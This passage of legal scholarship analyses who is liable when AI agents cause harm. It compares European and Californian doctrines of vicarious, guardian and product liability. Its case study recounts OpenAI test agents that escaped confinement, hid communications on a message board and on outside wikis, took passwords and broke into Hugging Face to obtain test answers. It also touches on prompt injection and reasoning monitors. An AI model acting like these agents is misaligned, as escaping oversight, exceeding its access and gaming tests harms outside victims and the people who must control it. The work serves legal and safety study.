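The main objection to all these proposals is that an AI agent commits no wrong. It has no legal duties to breach, and nobody knows what a reasonably careful agent would have done. A French employer is liable only if the clerk was careless.

The objection doesn't apply to every form of liability for others. French parents can be liable even when their child was not careless. In a 2011 judgment reproduced in teaching materials from Panthéon-Sorbonne, the Cour de cassation held that the child's act need only have directly caused the damage. Liability under section 833 doesn't depend on whether the animal did wrong either. A legislature could therefore make companies liable for whatever harm their agents cause, without applying a standard of care.

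This would go too far for agents that do business all day. An agent that wins an auction harms the other bidders, and one that finds a cheaper supplier harms the old one, though both acts would be lawful if a human did them. The rule on children rarely causes this problem because children rarely compete in business. For agents, courts need a way to separate wrongful harm from ordinary competition, and an obvious one is to compare what the agent did with what a human could lawfully have done. With deleted files or spoiled medicines, the harm itself is strong evidence that something was wrong.

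When the complaint is about quality, the Expert Group would also start from the human standard. A surgical robot has performed badly if it makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made. Once machines are better than people at preventing harm, the comparison would be with other available technology that the operator could be expected to use. If a hospital's robot cuts more neatly than any surgeon but less neatly than the best robots, the question would be whether the hospital should have used a better one, just as it would be for a hospital with an old X-ray machine. The group called this the most convincing answer but did not reach a final conclusion.

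Whether the company is liable can depend on what the court compares the agent with. Suppose that in every 10,000 disconnections the property company's clerks used to pick the wrong meter 20 times, 15 of them through carelessness. The agent picks the wrong one only 5 times, but 4 of these are mistakes that no careful clerk would make, such as disconnecting the pharmacy because its name appeared at the bottom of an email. The company pays for those 4 if the court compares each mistake with what a careful clerk would have done, but for none if it compares the agent's whole record with the clerks'. Under the Expert Group's test, the company also seems to avoid liability for all 5, unless it should have bought a better system. If a rival product would have made only 2 mistakes, the court still has to guess which of the 5 the rival would have avoided.

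Wagner has argued, in the context of manufacturers' liability, for judging a system's record as a whole. A machine will prevent many accidents that people cause and cause a few that people would have prevented, so judging it only by the latter makes a safe product look defective. For vicarious liability, though, comparing individual mistakes has an advantage. The mistakes no clerk would make are often ones a clerk would notice at a glance, and the company has a reason to pay a clerk to check for them only if it is liable for them. This liability would not deter the company from using the safer agent, because it paid for 15 accidents with clerks and pays for 4 with the agent.

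Judging an agent by comparison with other systems can also reward the wrong design. Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal*, examines this problem in product liability. A developer can either write explicit rules or train a model that approximates the desired behaviour. An explicit rule might be that the agent may disconnect only meters on the list of empty flats. If the software breaks that rule, the developer has little defence. The law may tolerate some inaccuracy in a trained model, because such models are approximate by nature. Lerch concludes that rule-based software may face stricter safety standards. If courts compared trained models only with other trained models, developers would have a reason to avoid explicit limits, even though these are among the simplest ways to keep an agent under control. A court could remove that reason by asking whether an explicit limit would have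 prevented the accident.

All these comparisons require evidence of what the agent did. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, compares the liability of employers and animal keepers with that of the manufacturers and users of "technical agents", and focuses on the risk that victims cannot enforce their claims, especially for lack of proof. The clerk can testify about the meter number. The dog can't explain why it ran into the road, but under section 833 the victim doesn't need an explanation. An AI agent can leave a more complete record than either, if the company decides to keep one. Under the Expert Group's proposal, if the operator has no log or won't hand it over, the court would presume that the log would have proved the victim's point. The operator could then recover its loss from a producer that had failed to build in the logging.

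### Agents as independent contractors

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts the comparison with human workers but argues that a user who gives an agent a goal and leaves the means to the agent resembles a client with an independent contractor. Yao concludes that such a user should generally not be liable for the agent's methods. Yao would instead shift liability to the developer or deployer that built the agent without adequate limits, comparing it to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools.

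In the leading example, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. On Yao's analysis, asking for meetings did not authorise a five-figure payment, so the companies behind the agent may be liable if they set no spending cap and required no confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent a general power to make payments, he would share the blame.

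Yao would have courts work this out from the agent's log. They would look for the goal the human set, any chain of steps from that goal to the harmful act, and the permissions the agent had. They would also check whether the agent had done something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders without asking first. Yao would expect developers to build in confirmation before such acts, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and records that reveal any tampering. If the logs are missing or selective, the court could hold that against whoever controlled the logging.

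These are good incentives for developers, and they closely match the features that make an agent controllable. The analogy to human contractors is less convincing. The law releases a contractor's client from liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but an AI agent owns nothing. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, which works when the developer is solvent and runs the model on its own servers. If the user downloaded the model from an anonymous publisher, the victim may have nobody to sue. The analogy would also produce a different result in the Netherlands, where article 6:171 makes a business liable for contractors who do part of its work.

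Users would have less reason to take care. A property company that told its agent to "sort out the empty flats" would be better protected from liability than one that specified how to check each meter, because the second company directed the means. Yao limits this effect by reducing protection for users who knowingly set an agent to run without approval, and by keeping deployers liable. A company that configures its own agent is presumably a deployer, while one that buys a finished service and types in a request is a user. The rule would therefore encourage companies to buy finished services and leave the limits to the seller. That is sensible for a spending cap, which any developer can build in, but less so for restricting the agent to empty flats, because only the property company knows which flats are empty.

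## When loss of control excuses the defendant

A company that is treated as an agent's guardian or employer can still argue that it had lost control by the time the harm happened. It might blame an outside event, or say that a thief or hacker had taken over the agent, or that the agent had stopped doing the company's work, like an employee who steals from customers. These defenses are all older than computers, and courts have usually interpreted them narrowly.

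### Oil on the road and a burst tyre

A guardian that is liable without fault can still avoid liability by proving an external cause, called *force majeure* in French law and *caso fortuito* in Italian law. In 2006 the full Cour de cassation excused the operator of the Paris metro after a woman threw herself in front of a train. The judges accepted that no employee could have predicted her act and noted that the operator had broken no safety rule. Supervision can therefore matter even under strict liability, because a guardian that has ignored safety rules will struggle to show that nothing could have prevented the accident.

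Italian courts pay particular attention to timing. If a car skids on oil, the road authority is liable if the oil had been there long enough for a patrol to find it, but usually not if a lorry spilled it a minute earlier.

Even a well-hidden defect in a thing does not excuse its guardian. French courts treat a tyre burst as internal to the car, so the car's guardian must pay damages. The guardian, unlike the injured pedestrian, at least chose the tyre. The courts likewise held that Trichard's seizure did not excuse him.

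Suppose the property company's agent cuts off the pharmacy's power because it has misread an ordinary list of meters. This resembles the burst tyre, because the mistake came from the model, its training and the permissions the company gave it, not from an outside event. Calling the mistake unpredictable doesn't help the company much, since German law holds people liable for their animals precisely because animals are unpredictable.

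Now suppose a prankster emails the company a message with a hidden instruction to disconnect the pharmacy, and the agent follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The company can at least blame an outsider, but it would probably still lose in France, because planted instructions are a well-known hazard and the company could have had a clerk approve each disconnection. An Italian court might ask how long the message had been in the inbox and whether anything should have alerted the company to it.

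Whether loss of control excuses a company depends largely on how precisely it had to foresee the event. Almost every escape is foreseeable if courts ask only whether the agent might get round a restriction somehow, but almost none is if they ask about the exact trick, which nobody can predict. The broader question gives companies the better incentive, because they can limit the agent's access to passwords and keep someone on call without knowing how the next escape will happen.

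German courts let force majeure excuse a railway or another strictly liable business only if the event is not so frequent that the business has to accept it as part of its operations. This condition would be useful for AI agents because a company whose agents break out every few weeks could not claim force majeure for the latest breakout.

Since 2016 the French Civil Code has defined force majeure in contract as an event beyond the debtor's control that the debtor could not reasonably have foreseen when making the contract, and whose effects the debtor could not have avoided by appropriate measures. Losing control of an agent therefore does not excuse a company unless the other two conditions are also met, although the phrase "beyond the debtor's control" would cover any such loss of control if read alone.

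### Stolen models and borrowed passwords

*Franck* suggests that a thief who copies a model's weights and uses the copy to defraud pensioners replaces the developer as guardian. Suppose such thefts would cause €4 million of expected harm, and ordinary security costing €1 million would prevent half of it. A developer whose liability ends with the theft saves nothing in damages by buying the security.

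German road traffic law has a better rule for stolen cars. A person who uses a car without the keeper's knowledge and consent becomes liable in the keeper's place, but the keeper remains liable too if the keeper's fault made the use possible. Under a similar rule for models, the developer would owe the €4 million only if it had neglected security, so it would spend the €1 million on security.

Hackers often don't need to steal the model, because someone who logs in with a customer's password can direct an agent that is still running on the developer's computers. Unlike the doctor in *Franck*, who could not stop his car once it had left the street, the developer can halt the agent as soon as it notices the intruder. A court could reasonably excuse the developer for harm done in the first few minutes and hold it liable for harm done over the following week. That would reward a developer for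 noticing quickly only if the court also asked when it should have noticed, since otherwise the developer could reduce its liability by not looking for intruders.

### Employees who act for themselves

French courts disagreed for years about whether employers are liable when employees misuse their jobs. The full Cour de cassation decided one such case in 1983. A tanker driver had been diverting heating oil for himself and, fearing discovery, emptied his load into a quarry, which polluted local water. The court held that his employer was not liable, because the driver had acted without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to his job.

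On 19 May 1988 the court settled on a stricter formula, under which an employer escapes liability only if the employee acted outside his functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to his duties. In that case, an insurance company's inspector had visited a customer at home, sold her savings products and kept part of her money. The company employed him to sell those products, so it had to compensate her even though it had not authorised the theft.

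Later judgments have made the excuse harder to use. In 2011 the court held an employer liable for a music teacher who had sexually assaulted pupils during his lessons, because his job had given him the time, the place and the means. Italian courts similarly ask whether the job made the wrong possible or easier. German courts distinguish between harm done in carrying out a task and harm for which the task merely provided an opportunity, which gives employers more room to avoid liability.

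A company might try to use the French formula by defining its agent's functions very narrowly. The property company could write that the agent "may contact the electricity supplier only about empty flats", and argue that disconnecting the pharmacy was outside its functions and unauthorised. That would satisfy at most two of the conditions, because the agent was still trying to deal with the empty flats and used the company's account to do so.

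It is hard to imagine an AI agent satisfying the condition about purposes. The inspector wanted the money for himself, so a court could at least ask whether he was still working for the insurer. An AI agent has no personal use for stolen money. If it pursues something other than its assigned task, that tendency came from its training or from what it read while working, and both are more closely connected to the company than to the victim.

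### When companies say that the system did it

The few courts that have heard this argument about automated systems have been reluctant to accept it. The Landgericht Kiel, a German regional court, decided one of the clearest cases on 29 February 2024. A business information website automatically collected notices from public registers. It matched one to the wrong company and announced that a solvent business was about to lose its registration for lack of assets. The operator argued that no human had been involved. The court accepted that nobody had made a deliberate decision about this entry, but held the operator responsible because it had deliberately chosen to use the software.

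That reasoning would apply to almost any agent. The case is less helpful on damages, because the business mainly wanted an order against repetition, and German courts grant such an order without proof of fault. An interim order that the Landgericht Hamburg made in September 2025 against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is less helpful on damages for the same reason. Grok had falsely stated on its X account that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, and the court treated the statement as xAI's.

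In November 2025 the Landgericht München I considered who was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. OpenAI argued that the users were, since their prompts had produced the text. The court disagreed because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design. OpenAI's inability to predict each answer did not shift responsibility to the user. Although this was a copyright case, the court looked for the party with influence over the system, much as a court would to identify a guardian.

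A defendant can win such a case by relying on its own care. The Hangzhou Internet Court found for the company in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company. Applying ordinary fault liability, it found that the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to reduce them. The user had also failed to prove real loss. The chatbot's autonomy was not a defence, and the warnings would not have helped a stranger who had never opened the app.

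Common law tribunals have reached similar results. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate.

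California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such defendants cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The European Parliament proposed a similar bar in 2020. The Californian statute still allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which can sound very like arguing that the agent acted on its own.

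### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

None of those cases involved an agent that had escaped from a restricted environment and harmed a stranger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through an internal service for downloading software, which they also used as a message board. They attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

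OpenAI's own chronology shows several points at which it could have acted differently.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access | Did not stop the agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
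| 5–6 July | An alert led responders to an administrator-level compromise of the download service | Took the service offline, revoked passwords and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No new alert in the chronology | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Did not notice the agents finding Hugging Face passwords and then breaking in | Kept the tests running |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity led to evidence of the break-in | Stopped the test, restricted network access and told Hugging Face |
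| 23–29 July | Found one more copy of the model still running | Shut down the model family by 23 July and the last copy on 29 July |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, Fatimah (2026) reported OpenAI's admission in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, a headline that set the tone for much of the coverage. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also wrote that the incident should never have occurred and that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

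Nguyen, a co-author of a Princeton report on the incident, and three colleagues object to calling the agents rogue. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), they argue that nothing suggests these agents could not be controlled. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it, and would start instead from management's decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July. The security specialist Cris Thomas made the same point to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, saying that humans had lowered the guardrails and decided to keep going after the warning signs.

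Whether the agents were out of control depends on what the company was trying to control. The evidence suggests that OpenAI could not reliably keep them inside the test environment while they were running. It blocked one way out on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another and rebuilt their message board in a different form. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using keys that the earlier agents had left behind.

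OpenAI could still switch the agents off. The models ran on computers under its direction, and it stopped the test within about a day of deciding to. Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI had this power, which matters most for liability, but they overstate some of the facts. They write that the tests allowed the agents to reach the open web, whereas on OpenAI's account the agents had to defeat the restrictions first. They also count 64 days of failures, from 26 May to 29 July, but OpenAI had stopped the hacking test by 20 July, after 55 days.

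Courts tend to confuse legal authority, the practical ability to control, and the actual exercise of control. OpenAI had legal authority over the agents throughout and could have stopped them. Between 10 and 13 July, however, it did not exercise control because nobody there knew what was happening. A rule based on actual control might therefore excuse OpenAI, but a rule based on the capacity to control would not.

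### The lawsuits and investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The group wants the court to prevent the company's AI agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

LASST relies on Assembly Bill 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But its main claim is under California's computer crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes others to access it. Barring the autonomy defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The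 late May and June warnings support this, but knowing that agents were misbehaving on its own network doesn't mean OpenAI knew they were inside somebody else's. Federal hacking law raises a similar problem. The law firm alert *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether that law reaches a company when an autonomous agent acted.

California filed its own suit on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, and argues that the attack was foreseeable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If many of these incidents came before July, they would badly damage any plea of force majeure, whereas later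 incidents would show only that the problem had continued. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it also suggests that the risk was well known in the industry.

Both cases are at an early stage. Hugging Face has separately demanded $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In August a coalition of 15 states complained in a letter of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure the safety of its products (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). A court applying an actual-control rule would have to decide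 which it was, because inability might excuse OpenAI but unwillingness would not.

### A wiki operator in Lyon, Munich or Milan

A less serious incident could raise these questions in Europe. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, to exchange tips on cheating at their tasks. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. When the moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September but disputes that it was hacking. It has sent the European Commission an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm and that the Commission has announced no enforcement step.

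A court may not treat the wiki as German. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that its host, Helmut Leitner, lives in Austria. Courts in most EU countries choose the applicable law under the Rome II Regulation. Article 4 generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted, with exceptions for parties who live in the same country and for cases much more closely connected with another country. The language of the site is irrelevant. If the damage occurred on servers in Austria, Austrian law would probably apply. The Austrian code makes a principal liable to third parties for a helper who is unfit for the job or whom the principal knows to be dangerous. If a court extended that rule to AI agents, OpenAI's liability could depend on what its staff knew by late May.

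DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, so the claim would be small. To compare the legal systems, suppose instead that the agents overwrite a wiki on a computer its operator owns, and that she pays a technician €5,000 to restore it. Suppose too that this happens in mid-July, after OpenAI has received the same warnings and made the same decisions as in the Hugging Face case, and that the law of her own country applies.

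In Lyon, her simplest claim would be that OpenAI's employees were careless when they advised against stopping the test and later restarted it. French employers are liable for their employees' carelessness, so the court would not have to decide what an agent is. She would have to prove that a careful employee would have decided otherwise, and that this would have saved her wiki. She could also sue OpenAI as the agents' guardian, if the court accepted that software can legally be a thing. Loss of control would then be a weak defence, because the agents' behaviour and the faulty download service were both part of OpenAI's own operations. Another company had written the service, but OpenAI ran it.

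If the court compared the agents to employees, OpenAI might rely on the 1988 formula. Breaking into other people's computers was unauthorised and outside the agents' functions, though most of them were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. But one agent wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task, and some agents collected passwords and access for the group even though this didn't help with their own tasks. Those agents are the closest parallel yet to the tanker driver. The comparison still fails in one respect, because OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

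OpenAI could not easily present one of its agents as the victim of a takeover by another, because neither was an outsider. The first agent had noted that nobody had asked it to harm real systems, but it went ahead after the second posted "GO" on the message board.

In Munich, the operator would probably rely on the general fault rule in section 823. German courts would probably treat the overwritten files as damage to her property because she owns the computer. If she had rented server space instead, she would have difficulty arguing that the law protected her data at all. She would also have to show that OpenAI had organised its testing badly. OpenAI has helped her case by announcing clearer rules since the incident on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. If the court applied section 831 by analogy, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. As in Kiel, she would not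 need to prove fault to obtain an order against repetition.

In Milan, she could sue OpenAI as custodian under article 2051. The comparison with oil on the road would weaken OpenAI's defence, because it had weeks to discover the problem. She could also rely on article 2050, which makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity liable unless they prove they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. A hacking test with safeguards switched off is a good candidate for a dangerous activity. The real wiki incident is a weaker candidate, because researchers think those agents were only answering difficult research questions.

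If the wiki let anyone edit it, OpenAI's best defence in all three countries might be that the operator had to expect some bad edits, whether or not OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A court might then reduce her damages or decide that ordinary edits did her no wrong. This defence would be much weaker if the agents had exploited a flaw to make changes that the site did not allow.

### Which facts about supervision matter

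Wherever OpenAI's care is relevant, the same few facts would be in dispute.

| Fact | Effect on OpenAI's defence |
|---|---|
| The test blocked direct internet access | Helps, because OpenAI had tried to confine the agents |
| The agents used flaws that nobody knew about | Helps, but less after 5 July, when OpenAI knew they could find such flaws |
| OpenAI repaired the service and reported a flaw to its maker in early July | Helps, though the repair did not last |
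| Staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July alert did not know its significance | Hurts, because the company failed to pass on a warning |
| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | Hurts, unless the risk to outsiders looked remote at the time |
| OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July | Hurts most, because waiting would have prevented the break-in |
| OpenAI did not run its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on this test | Hurts, because it already used them elsewhere |

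The decision to switch off safeguards is harder to judge. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. But a test of full hacking ability can't keep every safeguard on, and society benefits from knowing what a model can do before its release. Monitoring, however, would have let OpenAI watch the agents without changing what the test measured.

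OpenAI has stated that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A victim's lawyer would quote this statement prominently in the claim. OpenAI could answer that it refers to the system used in August, after OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and that the early July version might have missed the warning. The court would need to test the older version on the saved records, which only OpenAI has.

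Most of the damaging facts come from OpenAI's own publications, and they would help victims under the German fault rule or Italy's article 2050. A French court that held OpenAI liable as guardian would not need the late May warning or the missing monitors, so publishing those facts would harm OpenAI much less in court.

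## How European AI liability texts define control

French, German and Italian judges would have to decide the wiki operator's case under rules not written for AI. European institutions have been trying to write better ones since 2019. They have produced an expert report, a parliamentary resolution, a proposed directive that the European Commission later withdrew, and a directive that takes effect in December 2026. All four rely on control in some way but define it differently, so a developer that gave up control to reduce its liability would fare differently under each.

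### The operator with more control

The earliest of these texts is the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), which also contains the proposal to treat machines like human helpers. For some machines, the group went further and recommended strict liability for the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of running the machine and benefits from running it.

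The group's members had debated whether the producer or the owner should be liable without fault. Once cars drive themselves, most accidents will result from technical failures, which the producer is best placed to prevent. But the owner still decides when and where the car goes, and if the producer had to insure it, owners would pay for the insurance through a higher price. The group avoided choosing one for all cases. It replaced words like "owner" and "keeper" with "operator", and accepted that a machine can have two operators. The frontend operator mainly decides how to use the machine, like an owner who takes a self-driving car shopping. The backend operator keeps defining the machine's features and provides essential support, for example by updating the car's maps and software. Strict liability would fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk.

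Control in this sense ranges from switching a machine on to choosing its destination or its next task. The Expert Group noted that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone controls the details of what it does, and that updating its algorithms may then matter more than starting it. A developer therefore couldn't avoid liability by pointing to its system's autonomy, because greater autonomy would make the developer more likely to count as the operator with more control.

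Comparing the operators also guarantees that somebody is liable, which an actual-control rule does not. But the operator with less control escapes strict liability entirely. Suppose a supermarket uses delivery robots, and their developer has slightly more control than the supermarket because it can halt them remotely. The developer could then shift all the strict liability to the supermarket by removing that function, which would also make the robots more dangerous. The group's remedy for uncertainty, having legislators name the liable operator in advance, would also help here. For example, they could name the company that runs a self-driving car's system and enters the car in a national register. That company would remain liable even if it supervised the car less.

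Most AI agents would not have fallen under the strict rule. The group meant it for machines of a certain weight and speed that move among the public, such as drones and cleaning robots. In its example, a factory's transport robot leaves the building because of a faulty sensor and hits a passer-by, who should not have to prove that anyone was careless. The group would not normally have applied the rule to smart home appliances or surgical robots. An agent that deletes files has no weight or speed, so its operator would have been liable only for carelessness or under the rules on human helpers.

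### Parliament's ban on blaming the machine

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contains a complete draft regulation that uses the same two kinds of operator. Parliament approved it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft had no legal force, because only the Commission can formally propose such a law, and the Commission chose a different approach.

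The draft defines control as any action by an operator that influences how an AI system operates, and so how much risk it creates for other people. The word "action" is a weakness because a developer that has a stop function and never uses it has arguably taken no action, though it may have had the best chance of preventing the harm. The definition of a backend operator has a similar weakness. It covers only those who define the system's features and support it "on a continuous basis", so a developer could leave that category by ending its support.

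If there were several operators, the victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that paid could recover part of it from the others according to their degrees of control. Suppose an agent causes €1 million of damage, and a court assigns 70% of the control to the developer and 30% to the deployer. If the developer had given up enough of its powers to reduce its share to 40%, it would save €300,000, which the deployer would pay instead. If the deployer had no money, the developer would have to cover the deployer's share too, which gives a wealthy developer a reason to care about its customers' finances.

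The draft would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. Force majeure would have remained a defence, but operators could not have escaped liability by proving they had been careful or by arguing that an autonomous process had caused the harm. The drafters anticipated this last argument in one of the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), which describes an operator who claims that the harm was outside his or her control because the system had acted by itself.

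Operators of other systems would have been presumed to be at fault, but could have escaped liability by proving that they chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. This is a supervision-defence rule. Under the recitals, operators would have met the monitoring requirement only if they "actually and regularly" monitored the system and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities. They also could not have escaped liability by arguing that the system had caused the harm autonomously.

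The draft also dealt with the problem that *Franck*, the French stolen-car case, had left open. If an outsider caused harm by interfering with an ordinary AI system and could not be found or had no money, the operator would have had to pay. Companies would therefore have had a financial reason to keep hackers from taking over their agents.

The caps on damages would have weakened the strict rule considerably. The operator of a high-risk system would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses. Each limit would have applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation. The agent that might wipe a hospital's records could cause a €100 million loss. If control features costing €3 million reduced the chance of this from 10% to 2%, they would save the developer only €80,000 in expected damages under a €1 million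 cap, so the developer would leave them out. Parliament justified the low caps by contrasting a single operation that harms one person with a defect shared by a whole product line. That contrast is weak for software agents, because one operation can affect thousands of people.

### The Commission's route through fault

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to make it easier for victims to prove their case under national fault rules. It did not include strict liability. The Commission explained that national traditions differed and that products capable of endangering the public at large were not yet widely available. Most businesses that responded to its consultation also considered strict liability disproportionate. The proposal called for a review, five years after countries had adopted it, to consider whether a strict rule was necessary.

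Suppose the pharmacist's power fails because of a high-risk AI system that manages the safety of the electricity network, and its developer gave the engineers no effective way to override it. The pharmacist could first ask the developer for evidence. If the developer refused and the pharmacist had enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court could order disclosure. If the developer disobeyed that order during the lawsuit, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care the evidence concerned.

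The pharmacist would next have to connect the missing override to the power cut. Under article 4, the court would presume that the developer's fault had caused the system's output if that was reasonably likely in the circumstances. The developer could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the system had cut the power within a few milliseconds, before any engineer could have stopped it. The pharmacist would still have to prove that the system's output had caused the power cut.

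Article 4(2) listed the breaches that would count as fault in a claim against the developer of a high-risk system. One was failing to design the system so that people could effectively oversee it while it was in use. This would have reversed the incentive of an actual-control rule, because leaving out the override would have strengthened the victim's case against the developer. A deployer could similarly have been at fault for failing to monitor the system as instructed or to suspend it when necessary.

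The proposal also gave companies a reason to keep complete logs and hand them over. A court could not presume the causal link for a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence to prove it.

For most AI agents, however, the proposal would have done less, because its disclosure rules and list of breaches covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, the victim had to identify some other duty that the defendant had breached, and a court could presume causation only if the victim would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove. One example in the recitals fits an escaped agent well. If somebody breached a duty to limit where an AI system could operate, and the damage happened outside those limits, the breach had probably influenced the system's output. But the Commission said that its proposal created no new duties of care, so the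 duty to confine the agent would have had to come from other law.

The proposal also didn't cover harm caused by a person who acted on an AI system's advice, since the victim could then trace the harm to a human decision. A company might therefore have avoided these presumptions by adding an approval step to its agent. The victim could still have argued that the reviewer was careless, but that would have been hard to prove if the reviewer had approved a plausible-looking request in good faith.

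In 2024 the Commission's staff updated the text to match the final AI Act, and the updated version appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2024). The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela has since stressed opposition from national governments, telling Parliament that the Council, where those governments meet, had shown "a big reluctance" and that nobody had expected an agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

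### Control as the ability to update

Only the reform of product liability became law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals add that this includes software that customers use over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A victim suing under the directive can therefore ignore the French and Belgian debate about whether software is a thing.

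Article 4 defines "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a component, an update or a modification, or if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". This ability counts even if the manufacturer never uses it, so a developer that could have fixed a dangerous agent can't argue that it lacked control because it hadn't updated the agent for a year.

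| Text | What counts as control | What a developer gains by giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group | Influence over the risk, compared with that of other operators | Escapes strict liability as operator if somebody else then has more control |
| European Parliament | Actions that influence how the system operates | A smaller share of the damages |
| European Commission | No definition, but poor provision for human oversight counts as fault | Nothing, if the system is high-risk and people can no longer oversee it |
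| European Union | Supplying or authorising changes, or being able to supply updates | Better defences against defects that appear later |

The definition of control affects how a court judges whether a product is defective. Under article 7, the court considers all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and when the manufacturer released it or, if the manufacturer kept control after release, when that control ended. Suppose that in 2027 few household agents asked for confirmation before deleting files, but by 2030 almost all did. A developer that still updates its 2027 agent in 2030 will find it harder to argue that the 2027 standard should apply. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

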